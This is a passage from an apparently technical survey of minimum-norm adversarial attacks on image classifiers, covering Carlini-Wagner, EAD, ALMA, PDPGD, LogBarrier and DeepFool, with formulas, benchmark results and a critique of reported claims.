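An exact solver for a linear classifier could skip the search for a constant and use a huge one. In a deep network, a large constant makes the first steps lower the penalty as fast as possible, regardless of distance, and the attack can end on a more distant part of the boundary. Carlini and Wagner tried constants from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded with constants below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but produced larger perturbations. The smallest constant that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best found with any constant in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

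To compare penalties, Carlini and Wagner used 20 steps of binary search with 10,000 Adam iterations each. Each attack therefore took 200,000 gradient steps, or 400,000 queries at two per step, which is 200 times AttackBench's limit. Many of those steps were probably unnecessary, because 92% of the time Adam came within 5% of the optimum in its first 1,000 iterations.

### The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 attack starts with all pixels and removes them one at a time from the set it may change. It runs the ℓ2 attack, then estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying the pixel's change by the gradient of f at the adversarial example. It restores the pixel that contributed least to its original value and keeps it fixed. It repeats these steps, starting each time from the previous solution, until the ℓ2 attack fails with the remaining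 pixels.

The ℓ∞ norm does have a gradient almost everywhere, but it involves only the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, the gradient reduces the first and ignores the second, which may then grow past it. Gradient descent ends up oscillating between the two. The ℓ∞ attack replaces the norm with a penalty on every change larger than a limit τ:

> c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

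The limit τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with all changes below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues. Reaching 0.013, a typical ℓ∞ distance on CIFAR-10, takes about 41 reductions. Both versions start with a tiny c and double it until the attack works.

### Results against earlier attacks

Carlini and Wagner tested the three attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives the mean distance when the attacker targets each wrong class and keeps the closest result (on ImageNet, the closest from 100 random classes). JSMA is a greedy ℓ0 attack that changes two pixels at a time, and DeepFool is a fast attack that treats the network as locally linear. BIM is the fixed-budget attack described earlier, and they ran it at a series of budgets to find the smallest that succeeded.

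| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ0 (pixels) | Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 5.9 | 48 |
| ℓ0 (pixels) | JSMA, better of two versions | 17 | 20 | too slow to run |
| ℓ2 | Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| ℓ2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| ℓ∞ | Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |
| ℓ∞ | BIM | 0.14 | 0.0078 | 0.004 |

Every attack in the table that could run succeeded on every image. The CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, and images it already mislabelled count as distance 0, which lowers the means in that column.

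The gains were large in ℓ0 and ℓ2. In ℓ∞ the penalty attack had little advantage over BIM, a fixed-budget attack, when BIM was run with a search over budgets. On CIFAR-10 BIM found smaller perturbations, despite the paper's claim that its attacks are never worse. On ImageNet the mean perturbation for both attacks was about 1/255, the smallest change an image file can store. The penalty attack did better against random target classes, with a mean of 0.006 on ImageNet compared with 0.01 for BIM, but it ran about ten times slower.

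### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, a prominent defence at the time, trains two networks of the same shape. The first is trained with a softmax that divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature. Its output probabilities are then the labels for training the second network, also at temperature T. The defender uses the second network with the division removed. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence withstood both FGSM and the Jacobian-based attack (JSMA) used in its original evaluation.

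Defensive distillation worked by inflating the logits. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the division is removed. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute logits summed to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. At that scale the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, as it does for other extremely confident networks. This is why L-BFGS and DeepFool failed on distilled networks. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* notes that the defence can be seen as a form of gradient masking.

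Some attacks that fail against defensive distillation work again when the logits are scaled back down. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made this change and two other minor ones to a standard attack on MNIST. The modified attack reached the chosen target class for 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same correction did not help FGSM, and they could not explain why.

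The Carlini-Wagner attack needs no correction for distillation. Its hinge loss works directly on the logits, and the search over c adapts to their scale, so the attack succeeded on every image in all three norms. On MNIST, distillation raised the mean ℓ2 distance to a random target class only from 1.76 to 2.2. In the original distillation experiments, attack success fell from 91% at temperature T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100, but the distances found by Carlini-Wagner had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

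Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value, but their CIFAR-10 results are less clear, because the mean ℓ2 distance rose from 0.33 to 0.60 with distillation. Distillation may have moved the boundary somewhat further away, or the attack may have been less accurate on the distilled network. Attack results alone are not enough to tell which. Even so, 0.60 is a small distance for a CIFAR-10 image, whereas earlier attacks had suggested that distilled networks were nearly immune.

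### EAD: an ℓ1 penalty

The elastic-net attack of Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, adds an ℓ1 term to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

> c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂².

Setting β, the weight on the ℓ1 penalty, to 0 gives the original ℓ2 attack. Ordinary gradient descent handles the ℓ1 norm badly because of its kink at zero, and Chen and colleagues found that changing β barely affected the results when they used the tanh variable. They instead take a gradient step on the attack loss and the ℓ2 penalty, then shrink the perturbation. Any component that has changed by β or less returns to its original value, and every other component moves back by β. With β = 0.01, changes of 0.03, 0.005 and −0.02 become 0.02, 0 and −0.01. Repeating this leaves many pixels unchanged. The attack also clips each pixel to [0,1] and uses momentum to converge faster.

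EAD made penalty attacks practical for ℓ1 but still requires a search over c. It also minimises a mixture of two norms, so even an exact solution may not have the smallest ℓ1 size. In the two-pixel example, the smallest ℓ1 perturbation changes only x₂, but the exact EAD solution also changes x₁ unless β is at least 3.

### ALMA: a weight that adjusts during the attack

Later attacks run once and change the weight as they go. The rule is to raise the weight while the image is still classified correctly and lower it once the attack has succeeded. ALMA, the attack of Rony and colleagues, does this with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard tool for constrained optimisation. (A logarithmic barrier, which keeps the search on the misclassified side of the boundary, is another way to enforce the constraint.)

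ALMA measures the constraint by the DLR loss with its sign reversed. Call this value v; it is positive while the label is correct. The attack minimises distance + P(v), where

> P(v) = μv + μρv² + ρ²v³/6 if v ≥ 0, and P(v) = μv / (1 − ρv) if v < 0.

The multiplier μ plays the part of c, and ρ controls how sharply the penalty rises. The new multiplier comes from the slope of P at the current point:

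The attack computes a new multiplier μ̂ from the current multiplier μ, the penalty parameter ρ and the constraint value v. It uses μ̂ = μ + 2μρv + ρ²v²/2 if v ≥ 0, and μ̂ = μ / (1 − ρv)² if v < 0. It then smooths the change by setting μ ← αμ + (1 − α)μ̂.

If the logits are 10 for the correct class and 8 and 5 for its rivals, then v = 0.4. With initial values μ = ρ = 1 and α = 0.9, μ̂ is 1.88 and the multiplier μ rises to 1.088. If v were −0.4, μ̂ would be 0.51 and μ would fall to 0.951.

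A textbook augmented Lagrangian method nearly completes a minimisation before each update of μ. Rony and colleagues found this too slow for attacks of a few hundred steps, so they update μ at every step. Without the averaging in the last line, μ spiked and the search became unstable. On one MNIST image, averaging reduced the final ℓ2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. Every ten steps, ALMA multiplies ρ by 1.2 if it has not found an adversarial example and v has not fallen by at least 5%. It keeps the step size constant until its first success, then gradually reduces it to a hundredth of that size to refine the result.

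The table compares ALMA at 1,000 steps with the older penalty attacks, which run for up to 1,000 steps at each of nine values of c. Distances are medians, averaged over three networks per dataset. Pass counts combine forward and backward passes.

| Norm and dataset | Attack | Success | Median distance | Passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | EAD | 100% | 5.44 | 6,430 |
| ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | ALMA | 100% | 3.69 | 2,000 |
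| ℓ1, ImageNet | EAD | 100% | 12.83 | 5,641 |
| ℓ1, ImageNet | ALMA | 100% | 12.10 | 2,000 |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.40 | 15,950 |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | ALMA | 100% | 0.38 | 2,000 |
| ℓ2, ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 99.83% | 0.57 | 14,494 |
| ℓ2, ImageNet | ALMA | 100% | 0.35 | 2,000 |

Running the Carlini-Wagner attack for ten times as many steps per value of c did not improve its medians. The difference between it and ALMA was greatest on MNIST, where it succeeded on only 3% of images for one robustly trained network, while ALMA succeeded on every image for all four networks tested.

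Rony and colleagues turned a fixed-budget attack, the targeted Auto-PGD, into a minimum-norm attack by binary search over its budget. Its median ℓ2 distance equalled ALMA's on CIFAR-10 and was slightly smaller on ImageNet (0.34), but it needed five to six times as many passes. In ℓ1, some attacks designed for that norm found much smaller perturbations than ALMA on ImageNet, but they failed on 6 to 11% of images.

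Penalty attacks can also minimise distances other than ℓp norms, since they need only a distance with a usable gradient. ALMA did this for CIEDE2000, a measure of perceived colour difference, and for LPIPS, which compares images by the features that a neural network extracts from them. With LPIPS on CIFAR-10, a Carlini-Wagner attack with its full search over c found smaller perturbations than ALMA but needed more than six times as many passes.

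### PDGD and PDPGD: two opposed updates

Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, treat the same trade-off as a game between two players. One player changes the perturbation to minimise

> λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ · log(1 + e^margin),

while the other sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂, which are positive and sum to 1. The logistic penalty in the second term is a smooth version of the hinge. The player setting the weights looks only at whether the label is actually wrong. The weights change by a multiplicative update:

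> λ ← P(λ · exp(θg)).

Here g is the gradient of that player's objective with respect to the weights, θ is a learning rate that starts at 0.1, and P projects the weights so they sum to 1 again. The rule raises λ₂ while the classifier still labels the input correctly and lowers it once the label is wrong. Matyasko and Chau smooth the weights with a moving average, as ALMA does, and the attack keeps the smallest successful perturbation it has found.

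In the two-pixel example, the optimum lies on the boundary when λ₂ = 2/7 (about 0.286). It falls short of the boundary when λ₂ is smaller and passes it when λ₂ is larger, because the logistic penalty keeps falling after the label has changed. The updates raise λ₂ when it is below 2/7 and lower it when it is above, so no outer search is needed.

This first attack, PDGD, takes ordinary gradient steps (with Adam) and works best for smooth norms. PDPGD extends it to the others. It takes a gradient step on the penalty alone and then applies a proximal step, which reduces the norm directly. The form of that step depends on the norm:

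- For ℓ1, it shrinks every component towards zero by the same amount, as EAD does.
- For ℓ2, it shortens the whole perturbation by a fixed length.
- For ℓ∞, it lowers the largest components to a common cap. A step of strength 0.3 turns (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) into (0.3, 0.3, 0.1).
- For ℓ0, it sets components below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. On colour images it treats a pixel's three channels as one group.

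The ℓ∞ step reduces all the largest changes together, which avoids the oscillation that Carlini and Wagner encountered. The strength of each step depends on λ₁/λ₂, so the perturbation shrinks less while the attack is still failing.

Matyasko and Chau tested their attacks on three networks each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, but did not compare them with ALMA. Their attacks found the smallest average perturbation in 35 of 36 combinations of network and norm. In the other, on an ImageNet network, EAD's average ℓ1 distance was 40.42 and theirs was 47.87. Most of the gains over the older penalty attacks were modest. On CIFAR-10, with ten restarts, their average ℓ2 distances were about 4% smaller than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and their ℓ1 distances were 4 to 8% smaller than EAD's, in less than a tenth of the running time. On an MNIST network trained for ℓ∞ robustness,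 however, the average ℓ2 distance was 2.08 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 1.11 for theirs, so an evaluation that relied on the older attack would have overstated the distance to the boundary by almost a factor of two.

A single run takes 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, but the main results use up to 100 restarts and then another 500 steps to refine the best perturbation. The total is about 101,000 queries per image with 100 restarts, or about 11,000 with ten.

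Matyasko and Chau also compared their attacks, which cover all budgets at once, with separate PGD runs at five budgets per network. Averaged over networks and budgets, their attacks gave the lowest robust accuracy of any attack in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and norm. In the twelfth, ℓ∞ on the reduced ImageNet, PGD gave 27.39% and their attack 27.54%. Their attack saved little time in the ℓ∞ test on CIFAR-10, where 100 restarts took 12,060 seconds, compared with 12,267 for PGD at all five budgets. PGD could skip any image it had already broken at a smaller budget.

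## How does the logarithmic-barrier attack work, and what did it show?

The penalty attacks start at or near the original image, which the network labels correctly, and push it outwards until the label changes. LogBarrier, the attack of Finlay and colleagues, instead starts from a noisy version of the image that the network already mislabels and pulls it back towards the original. A penalty that grows without limit near the decision boundary keeps the image on the mislabelled side, so every point the attack settles on is an adversarial example. A Carlini-Wagner run with too small a constant finds no adversarial example, whereas LogBarrier has one as soon as it has a starting point, though that example may not be close to the original.

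### A barrier in front of the decision boundary

Let f_c be the network's output for the correct class and f_max its highest output for any other class. LogBarrier minimises

> m(δ) − λ log(f_max − f_c),

where m measures the size of the perturbation and λ is a positive weight. The difference f_max − f_c is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive while the label is wrong. The second term is the barrier. It goes to infinity as the difference approaches zero, but only slowly: with λ = 0.1, it adds 0.23 to the objective when the difference is 0.1 and 0.69 when the difference is 0.001. Lowering λ confines the barrier's effect to a thinner layer next to the boundary. In the limit it costs nothing on the mislabelled side and is infinite at the boundary, which is the original constraint. Logarithmic barriers are a textbook method for problems with inequality constraints.

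The attack has four steps:

1. It adds random noise of growing strength to the original image, clipping the pixels to [0,1] each time, until the network mislabels the result. A photograph of something else would also do, but Finlay and colleagues found that noise gives a closer start.
2. It minimises the objective by gradient descent with λ fixed, clipping again after every step.
3. If a step restores the correct label, the attack moves the new point halfway back to the previous one, and repeats this until the label is wrong again.
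4. Once the steps become negligible or reach a set number, it multiplies λ by 0.75 and continues from the current point.

The third step always ends, because the previous point was mislabelled. Finlay and colleagues included this step as a safeguard because the barrier's gradient is huge very close to the boundary, so one update can move the image a long way, possibly out of the mislabelled region. They rarely saw this happen.

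In the two-pixel example, the margin at distance t along the shortest route was 2 − 5t, and the boundary lay at t = 0.4. With squared ℓ2 length as the measure of size, the attack minimises

> t² − λ log(5t − 2), for t > 0.4.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2t = 5λ/(5t − 2), or t² − 0.4t − λ/2 = 0, so the minimum is at

> t = (0.4 + √(0.16 + 2λ)) / 2.

For λ = 0.1, the minimum is at exactly 0.5. It falls to 0.428 after five reductions of λ, 0.407 after ten and 0.402 after fourteen. These minima form what optimisers call the central path, which leads to the nearest boundary point as λ goes to zero. If a step jumped from 0.44 to 0.38, where the label is correct, moving halfway back would put the image at 0.41, where the label is wrong again.

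LogBarrier uses the same sequence of λ values for every image. This avoids a separate search for each image but makes the attack stop slightly past the boundary.

| Default setting | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values of λ | 15 | 25 |
| First and last λ | 0.1 and 0.0018 | 0.1 and 0.0001 |
| Gradient steps for each λ | up to 200 | up to 1,000 |
| Gradient steps in total | up to 3,000 | up to 25,000 |
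| Step size | 0.005 | 0.1 |

To avoid the oscillation that the ℓ∞ norm causes in gradient descent, Finlay and colleagues replace the norm with a weighted average of all the changes:

> ‖δ‖∞ ≈ Σ |δᵢ| exp(α|δᵢ|) / Σ exp(α|δᵢ|).

The exponential gives the largest changes nearly all the weight, and the average approaches the true maximum as α grows. If two components of an image change by 0.5 and 0.499, and α = 100, the average is 0.4995. Its gradient splits between the two components in a ratio of about 55 to 45, so gradient descent shrinks both together. A small α would not work on a full-size image. With α = 10 and 3,070 unchanged components, the zeros would outweigh the two large changes, and the average would be about 0.04.

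### Results on ordinary networks

Finlay and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 500 from ImageNet. On ImageNet, the attack had to push the correct class out of the network's top five predictions, which is harder than changing the top prediction. For this version, they summed five barriers, one for each of the five highest outputs.

The comparison used the rival attacks from Foolbox, a software library, with default settings. *Foolbox* (2017) describes attacks that tune their own settings to find the smallest perturbation, so even the fixed-budget attacks in this comparison searched for the smallest distance.

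The table gives each attack's mean ℓ2 distance and, in brackets, the share of images it broke at a fixed perturbation size. That size was 2.3 on MNIST, 120/255 (0.47) on CIFAR-10 and 1 on ImageNet. The Boundary Attack is an older method that also starts from a misclassified image but uses no gradients.

| Network | LogBarrier | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | Boundary Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
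| MNIST | 1.29 (99.1%) | 1.27 (98.5%) | 2.54 (52.6%) | 1.41 (97.2%) |
| CIFAR-10, shallow | 0.163 (98.7%) | 0.172 (97.3%) | 0.318 (86.6%) | 0.163 (98.7%) |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 0.121 (99.9%) | 0.239 (90.4%) | 0.688 (59.8%) | 0.111 (99.6%) |
| ImageNet | 0.382 (98.4%) | 0.886 (74.9%) | 0.421 (90.0%) | 1.55 (48.8%) |

LogBarrier broke the most images on every network, tying with the Boundary Attack on one, but it did not always find the smallest perturbations. The Carlini-Wagner attack had a slightly lower mean perturbation size on MNIST, and the Boundary Attack had a lower mean on the deep CIFAR-10 network. The barrier remaining at the end of the run could account for most of the CIFAR-10 difference. When the attack minimizes squared ℓ2 length against any linear classifier, it ends at a distance of (d + √(d² + 2λ))/2, where d is the minimal distance and λ is the barrier's weight. With the default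 final λ, an image with a minimal distance of 0.111 would end at 0.119. This effect is negligible at MNIST distances, so it does not explain the Carlini-Wagner result.

LogBarrier's advantage was mostly on the hardest images. On the deep CIFAR-10 network, the standard deviation of its distances was 0.08, compared with 0.43 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 1.07 for PGD. The other two attacks found small perturbations for most images but very large ones for a few, which raised their mean distances.

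In ℓ∞ the only rival was BIM.

| Network | Size | Broken by LogBarrier | Broken by BIM | LogBarrier mean | BIM mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 94.8% | 73.4% | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow | 8/255 | 100% | 93.1% | 0.0062 | 0.0114 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 8/255 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 0.0051 | 0.0270 |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 95.2% | 99.6% | 0.0127 | 0.0024 |

BIM did better than LogBarrier on ImageNet. Finlay and colleagues call the difference slight, which is fair for the share of images misclassified but not for the mean distance. LogBarrier's mean distance was five times as large as BIM's. On this dataset, LogBarrier was the attack with a few very bad results, and the standard deviation of its distances was about 0.04, three times the mean.

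The paper reports two different MNIST results for BIM on the same undefended network at the same perturbation size. One table has it breaking 73.4% of images, and another has 62.5%. LogBarrier breaks 94.8% in both tables, so its lead is large either way, at 21 or 32 percentage points. The conference poster by Finlay and colleagues repeats the 73.4% figure.

A more serious problem is that the attacks did not use equal computation. According to the Foolbox documentation page *Gradient-based attacks*, the iterative ℓ∞ attack takes 10 gradient steps by default and repeats them at each of the 20 steps of a binary search over the budget. That comes to about 200 gradient steps, while LogBarrier may take 25,000. BIM might have done considerably better with more steps. Finlay and colleagues published no running times, stating only that LogBarrier is typically faster than the Boundary Attack because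 it can use gradients.

### Why inflated logits do not stop it

Extremely large logits, which defeated several earlier attacks, affect the barrier differently. If F stands for f_max − f_c, the barrier's gradient is

> ∇(−λ log F) = −λ ∇F / F.

When f is the vector of logits, multiplying all of them by a constant multiplies both ∇F and F by that constant, so the constant cancels. The same cancellation appears in the linear formula for the end point, which contains the minimal distance and λ but neither the margin nor the length of its gradient.

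Another explanation, from Finlay and colleagues, is that the barrier is almost zero away from the boundary, so the attack just reduces the distance until it is very close to the boundary and the barrier takes effect. BIM, by contrast, starts on the correctly labelled side, where it needs a usable gradient from its first step.

Their explanation fits a barrier built from probabilities, but the cancellation there is only partial. Suppose there are two classes, the wrong one leads by g in the original logits, and the defender multiplies the logits by s. The barrier's slope with respect to g is then λ·s/sinh(sg), where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. A barrier built from logits would have a slope of λ/g for every s. At a lead of 0.01, multiplying the logits by 20 reduces the slope only from 100λ to 99λ. At a lead of 1, it reduces the slope from 0.85λ to less than a ten-millionth of λ. The barrier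 remains only in a very thin layer near the decision boundary, which an ordinary gradient step can jump across.

To test this kind of defence, Finlay and colleagues changed the softmax temperature T of their networks so that the probabilities moved closer to 0 and 1. A higher T in their experiment means more extreme probabilities, the reverse of its meaning in defensive distillation. Changing T only rescales the logits, so it doesn't move the decision boundary. The table, which also includes their adversarially trained networks, gives the share of images each attack broke at an ℓ∞ size of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and the distance it needed to break 90% of the images.

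| Network | Broken by LogBarrier | Broken by BIM | LogBarrier, distance for 90% | BIM, distance for 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, undefended | 94.8% | 62.5% | 0.227 | 0.460 |
| MNIST, T = 2 | 99.8% | 32.9% | 0.195 | not reached |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 95.4% | 53.8% | 0.285 | 0.651 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 98.7% | 75.8% | 0.0078 | 0.066 |
| CIFAR-10, T = 20 | 54.4% | 43.9% | 0.153 | not reached |
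| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 48.1% | 54.9% | 0.096 | 0.138 |

Finlay and colleagues conclude that LogBarrier easily overcomes the obfuscation on both datasets. The MNIST result supports them. LogBarrier even did better at the higher temperature, with the distance for 90% of the images falling from 0.227 to 0.195. Since the boundary had not moved, LogBarrier's figure for the undefended network was too high.

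The CIFAR-10 result does not support them. LogBarrier's share fell by 44 percentage points, more than BIM's, and its distance for 90% of the images rose about twentyfold although the boundary had not moved. LogBarrier was still the better of the two attacks, but anyone relying on it would have badly overestimated this network's robustness.

The drop also suggests that the barrier used probabilities in these experiments. With logits, the change of temperature would have cancelled out, and the results would have differed only because of the random starts. A very thin barrier would explain the large distances. The image moves towards the original until it reaches the boundary, where the correction for restored labels stops it. To get closer, it would have to move along the boundary, and it needs the barrier's gradient to determine which direction to take.

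### The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network

On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, BIM broke more images than LogBarrier when the permitted perturbation was small, but fewer when it was large. At 4/255, BIM broke 31.6% of the images and LogBarrier 23.4%. At 8/255, the usual budget, the figures were 54.9% and 48.1%. To break 90% of the images, LogBarrier needed a perturbation of 0.096 (about 24/255), while BIM needed 0.138 (about 35/255).

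The lower estimate of robust accuracy is the better one at each budget, and neither attack gives the lower estimate over the whole range. At 8/255, BIM's estimate is 45.1% and LogBarrier's is 51.9%. At a budget of 0.1, LogBarrier gives the lower estimate, below 10%.

The way the attacks search may explain the crossing. BIM starts at the original image, so it is good at finding adversarial examples nearby, but ten steps may be too few for images that need a large and carefully shaped perturbation. LogBarrier starts far away and settles at whichever part of the boundary it reaches, which is nearly always reasonably close but not necessarily the nearest. The difference in computation may also explain the crossing, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

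Finlay and colleagues emphasise the hard images, concluding that LogBarrier can break all the images on the defended network with a smaller perturbation than BIM needs on the undefended one. But to break 90% of the images, BIM needs a perturbation of only 0.066 on the undefended network, which is less than LogBarrier needs on the defended one. LogBarrier needs the smaller perturbation only for the last tenth of the images, at sizes several times the customary budget.

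### Did adversarial training fail on MNIST?

The boldest claim in the paper concerns adversarial training on MNIST. LogBarrier needed a perturbation of 0.227 to break 90% of the images on the undefended network and 0.285 on the adversarially trained one. Finlay and colleagues conclude that the training did not significantly increase the distance needed to break all images, and that this casts doubt on adversarial training as a defence. (They also attacked an MNIST network with a proven guarantee, which held.)

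They trained the network in this experiment themselves, using the method of Mądry and colleagues, and it was not a good example of that method. LogBarrier broke 95.4% of the images at a perturbation size of 0.3. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) reports that the MNIST network released by Mądry and colleagues still classified 88.0% of images correctly at that size under the best evaluation known two years later. LogBarrier's strength cannot fully explain the difference, because ten-step BIM also broke 53.8% of the images on the network they had trained.

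Pintor and colleagues measured median distances with three minimum-norm attacks. The medians were between 0.134 and 0.138 on an undefended MNIST network and between 0.330 and 0.339 on the released network, about two and a half times as large. Adversarial training can therefore move the boundary on MNIST much farther from the images. In the LogBarrier experiment, one attempt at adversarial training did not do this, and a weak attack would have made it look more successful than it was. With BIM, the measured distance for 90% of the images was 0.651, more than twice the distance actually needed.

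### A second version, and contradictory results

The same group soon revised the attack in *A principled approach for generating adversarial images under non-smooth dissimilarity metrics* (Pooladian, Finlay and colleagues, 2019), keeping the barrier but removing the need for a differentiable measure of size. The new version, ProxLogBarrier, takes a gradient step on the barrier alone and then the same kind of proximal step on the norm as PDPGD, so it no longer needs the smooth average in ℓ∞. It runs for 900 steps by default and, unlike the first version, keeps the closest adversarial example it has found.

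The proximal step also lets the attack minimise measures that have no useful gradient. In ℓ0, the median perturbation on an undefended MNIST network changed 6 pixels, compared with 11 for SparseFool, a sparse relative of DeepFool, and 25 for JSMA. On CIFAR-10 the median was 39 pixels, about half of what the best rival needed. Pooladian and colleagues also minimised total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels of the perturbation. A flat perturbation has low total variation, and on colour images the attack often produced a faint tint over the whole picture.

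Measured in ℓ2 distance, ProxLogBarrier had the smallest median perturbation on all three undefended networks, tied with the original LogBarrier on MNIST. But on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the Carlini-Wagner attack had a smaller median than ProxLogBarrier, 0.660 compared with 0.726.

Pooladian and colleagues also ran the original LogBarrier again for comparison, and its ℓ∞ results were far worse than in the first paper.

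| Network and size | Broken by LogBarrier, first paper | Broken by LogBarrier, second paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, undefended, 0.3 | 94.8% | 73.9% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained, 0.3 | 95.4% | 11.9% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended, 8/255 | 98.7% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, 8/255 | 48.1% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended, 8/255 | 95.2% | 7.7% |

Differences in how the networks were trained could explain the drop on adversarially trained MNIST. That explanation is less convincing for ImageNet, where both papers attacked an undefended 50-layer network of the same design and used the top-five criterion. The attack's settings are a more likely cause. Pooladian and colleagues say one advantage of the new version is that it needs fewer adjustments than LogBarrier, so the good results in the first paper may have depended on careful tuning.

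The second paper also contradicts the claim about MNIST. Adversarial training nearly doubled ProxLogBarrier's median ℓ∞ distance, from 0.167 to 0.324. At a perturbation size of 0.3, the attack succeeded on every image against the undefended network and on 32.9% against the adversarially trained one.

ProxLogBarrier remained weak on ImageNet in ℓ∞. At 8/255, it broke only 33.8% of the images on the undefended network, whereas PGD broke 98.6% and DeepFool broke all of them. Its median distance was 0.067, about 27 times PGD's 0.0025. Pooladian and colleagues suspect that the decision boundaries of ImageNet networks are too irregular in this norm for an attack that stays close to them, while PGD has more room to find some adversarial example quickly. As a remedy on ImageNet, they used softmax probabilities instead of logits in the barrier, so scale no longer cancels exactly.

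Only the logarithmic-barrier attack was timed, because the Foolbox versions of the other attacks did not make full use of a graphics processor. It took 75.5 seconds on one ImageNet image in ℓ∞, and 30.9 seconds on a batch of 25 CIFAR-10 images.

Later researchers have mostly not used the logarithmic-barrier attack. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues selected seven minimum-norm attacks, including ALMA, PDGD and PDPGD but neither version of LogBarrier. They allow each attack 1,000 queries per run, whereas the original LogBarrier, at its default settings, could use about 50,000 queries on one image in ℓ∞ and 6,000 in ℓ2.

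## How do attacks follow the decision boundary?

LogBarrier uses a penalty to keep its images on the mislabelled side of the decision boundary. Other attacks estimate the boundary's position and orientation, and use that estimate to choose each step. In ℓ2, they rely on the fact that the shortest line from an image to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, unless the limits on pixel values prevent this. The gradient of the margin is also perpendicular to the boundary, so at the nearest boundary point the perturbation and the gradient lie along the same line. Boundary points further away can also satisfy this condition, so it does not guarantee that an attack has found the nearest one.

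### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the margin as linear around the current image. The boundary then becomes a plane, and a formula gives the shortest step to it:

> step = −margin(x) · ∇margin(x) / ‖∇margin(x)‖₂².

In the linear example, DeepFool's step is −2/25 times (3, 4), or (−0.24, −0.32), which is the exact minimal perturbation. With several classes, there is one plane for each rival class, and DeepFool steps to the nearest plane. It finds that plane with the same ratio that MALT later used to choose its targets. A version of DeepFool for ℓ∞ is also exact in the linear example.

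In a deep network, the plane only approximates the boundary, so DeepFool computes a new plane at each new point and stops once the label changes. It then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On a CIFAR-10 network, its average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 length, compared with 2.4% for the L-BFGS attack. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds, while L-BFGS took more than 50. FGSM's perturbations were about five times as large as DeepFool's on that network and 25 times as large on an ImageNet network. Those ratios overstate DeepFool's advantage, because FGSM is an ℓ∞ attack and had to use a single budget for the whole dataset. When the researchers measured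 both attacks in ℓ∞ on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FGSM's perturbations were only two to three times as large.

They also showed how a coarse attack can distort an experiment's results. After training a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples, they measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. FGSM exaggerated the effect of the training and missed a loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first extra pass through the data.

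### Overshooting and stopping at a poor point

DeepFool overshoots the boundary when the margin falls faster along the attack's path than it did at the start. Suppose the margin at distance t is 1 − t − t². The slope at the start is −1, and DeepFool assumes it stays constant, so it steps to t = 1. The label has changed there, so the attack stops, although the boundary is at t = 0.618. A line search back towards the original image would correct this error.

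A line search cannot correct a wrong direction. Take a black two-pixel image, (0, 0), and a curved boundary given by

> margin(x) = 1 − 2x₁ − 4x₁x₂.

At the original image the gradient is (−2, 0), so DeepFool changes only the first pixel and reaches the boundary at (0.5, 0), a distance of 0.5. The gradient there is (−2, −2), at 45 degrees to the line of the perturbation. DeepFool does not search for the nearest boundary point, which is about (0.36, 0.19), at a distance of 0.409.

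Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, found both faults in real networks. On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's success rate dropped sharply only when they shortened its perturbations to about 90% of their length, so the attack typically went too far. They also measured the angle between the perturbation and the gradient, whose cosine should be 1 at the nearest boundary point. The cosine averaged 0.89 on a small network but 0.14 (an angle of 82 degrees) on a larger one.

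SuperDeepFool adds a correction. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the margin's gradient g at that point, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along g:

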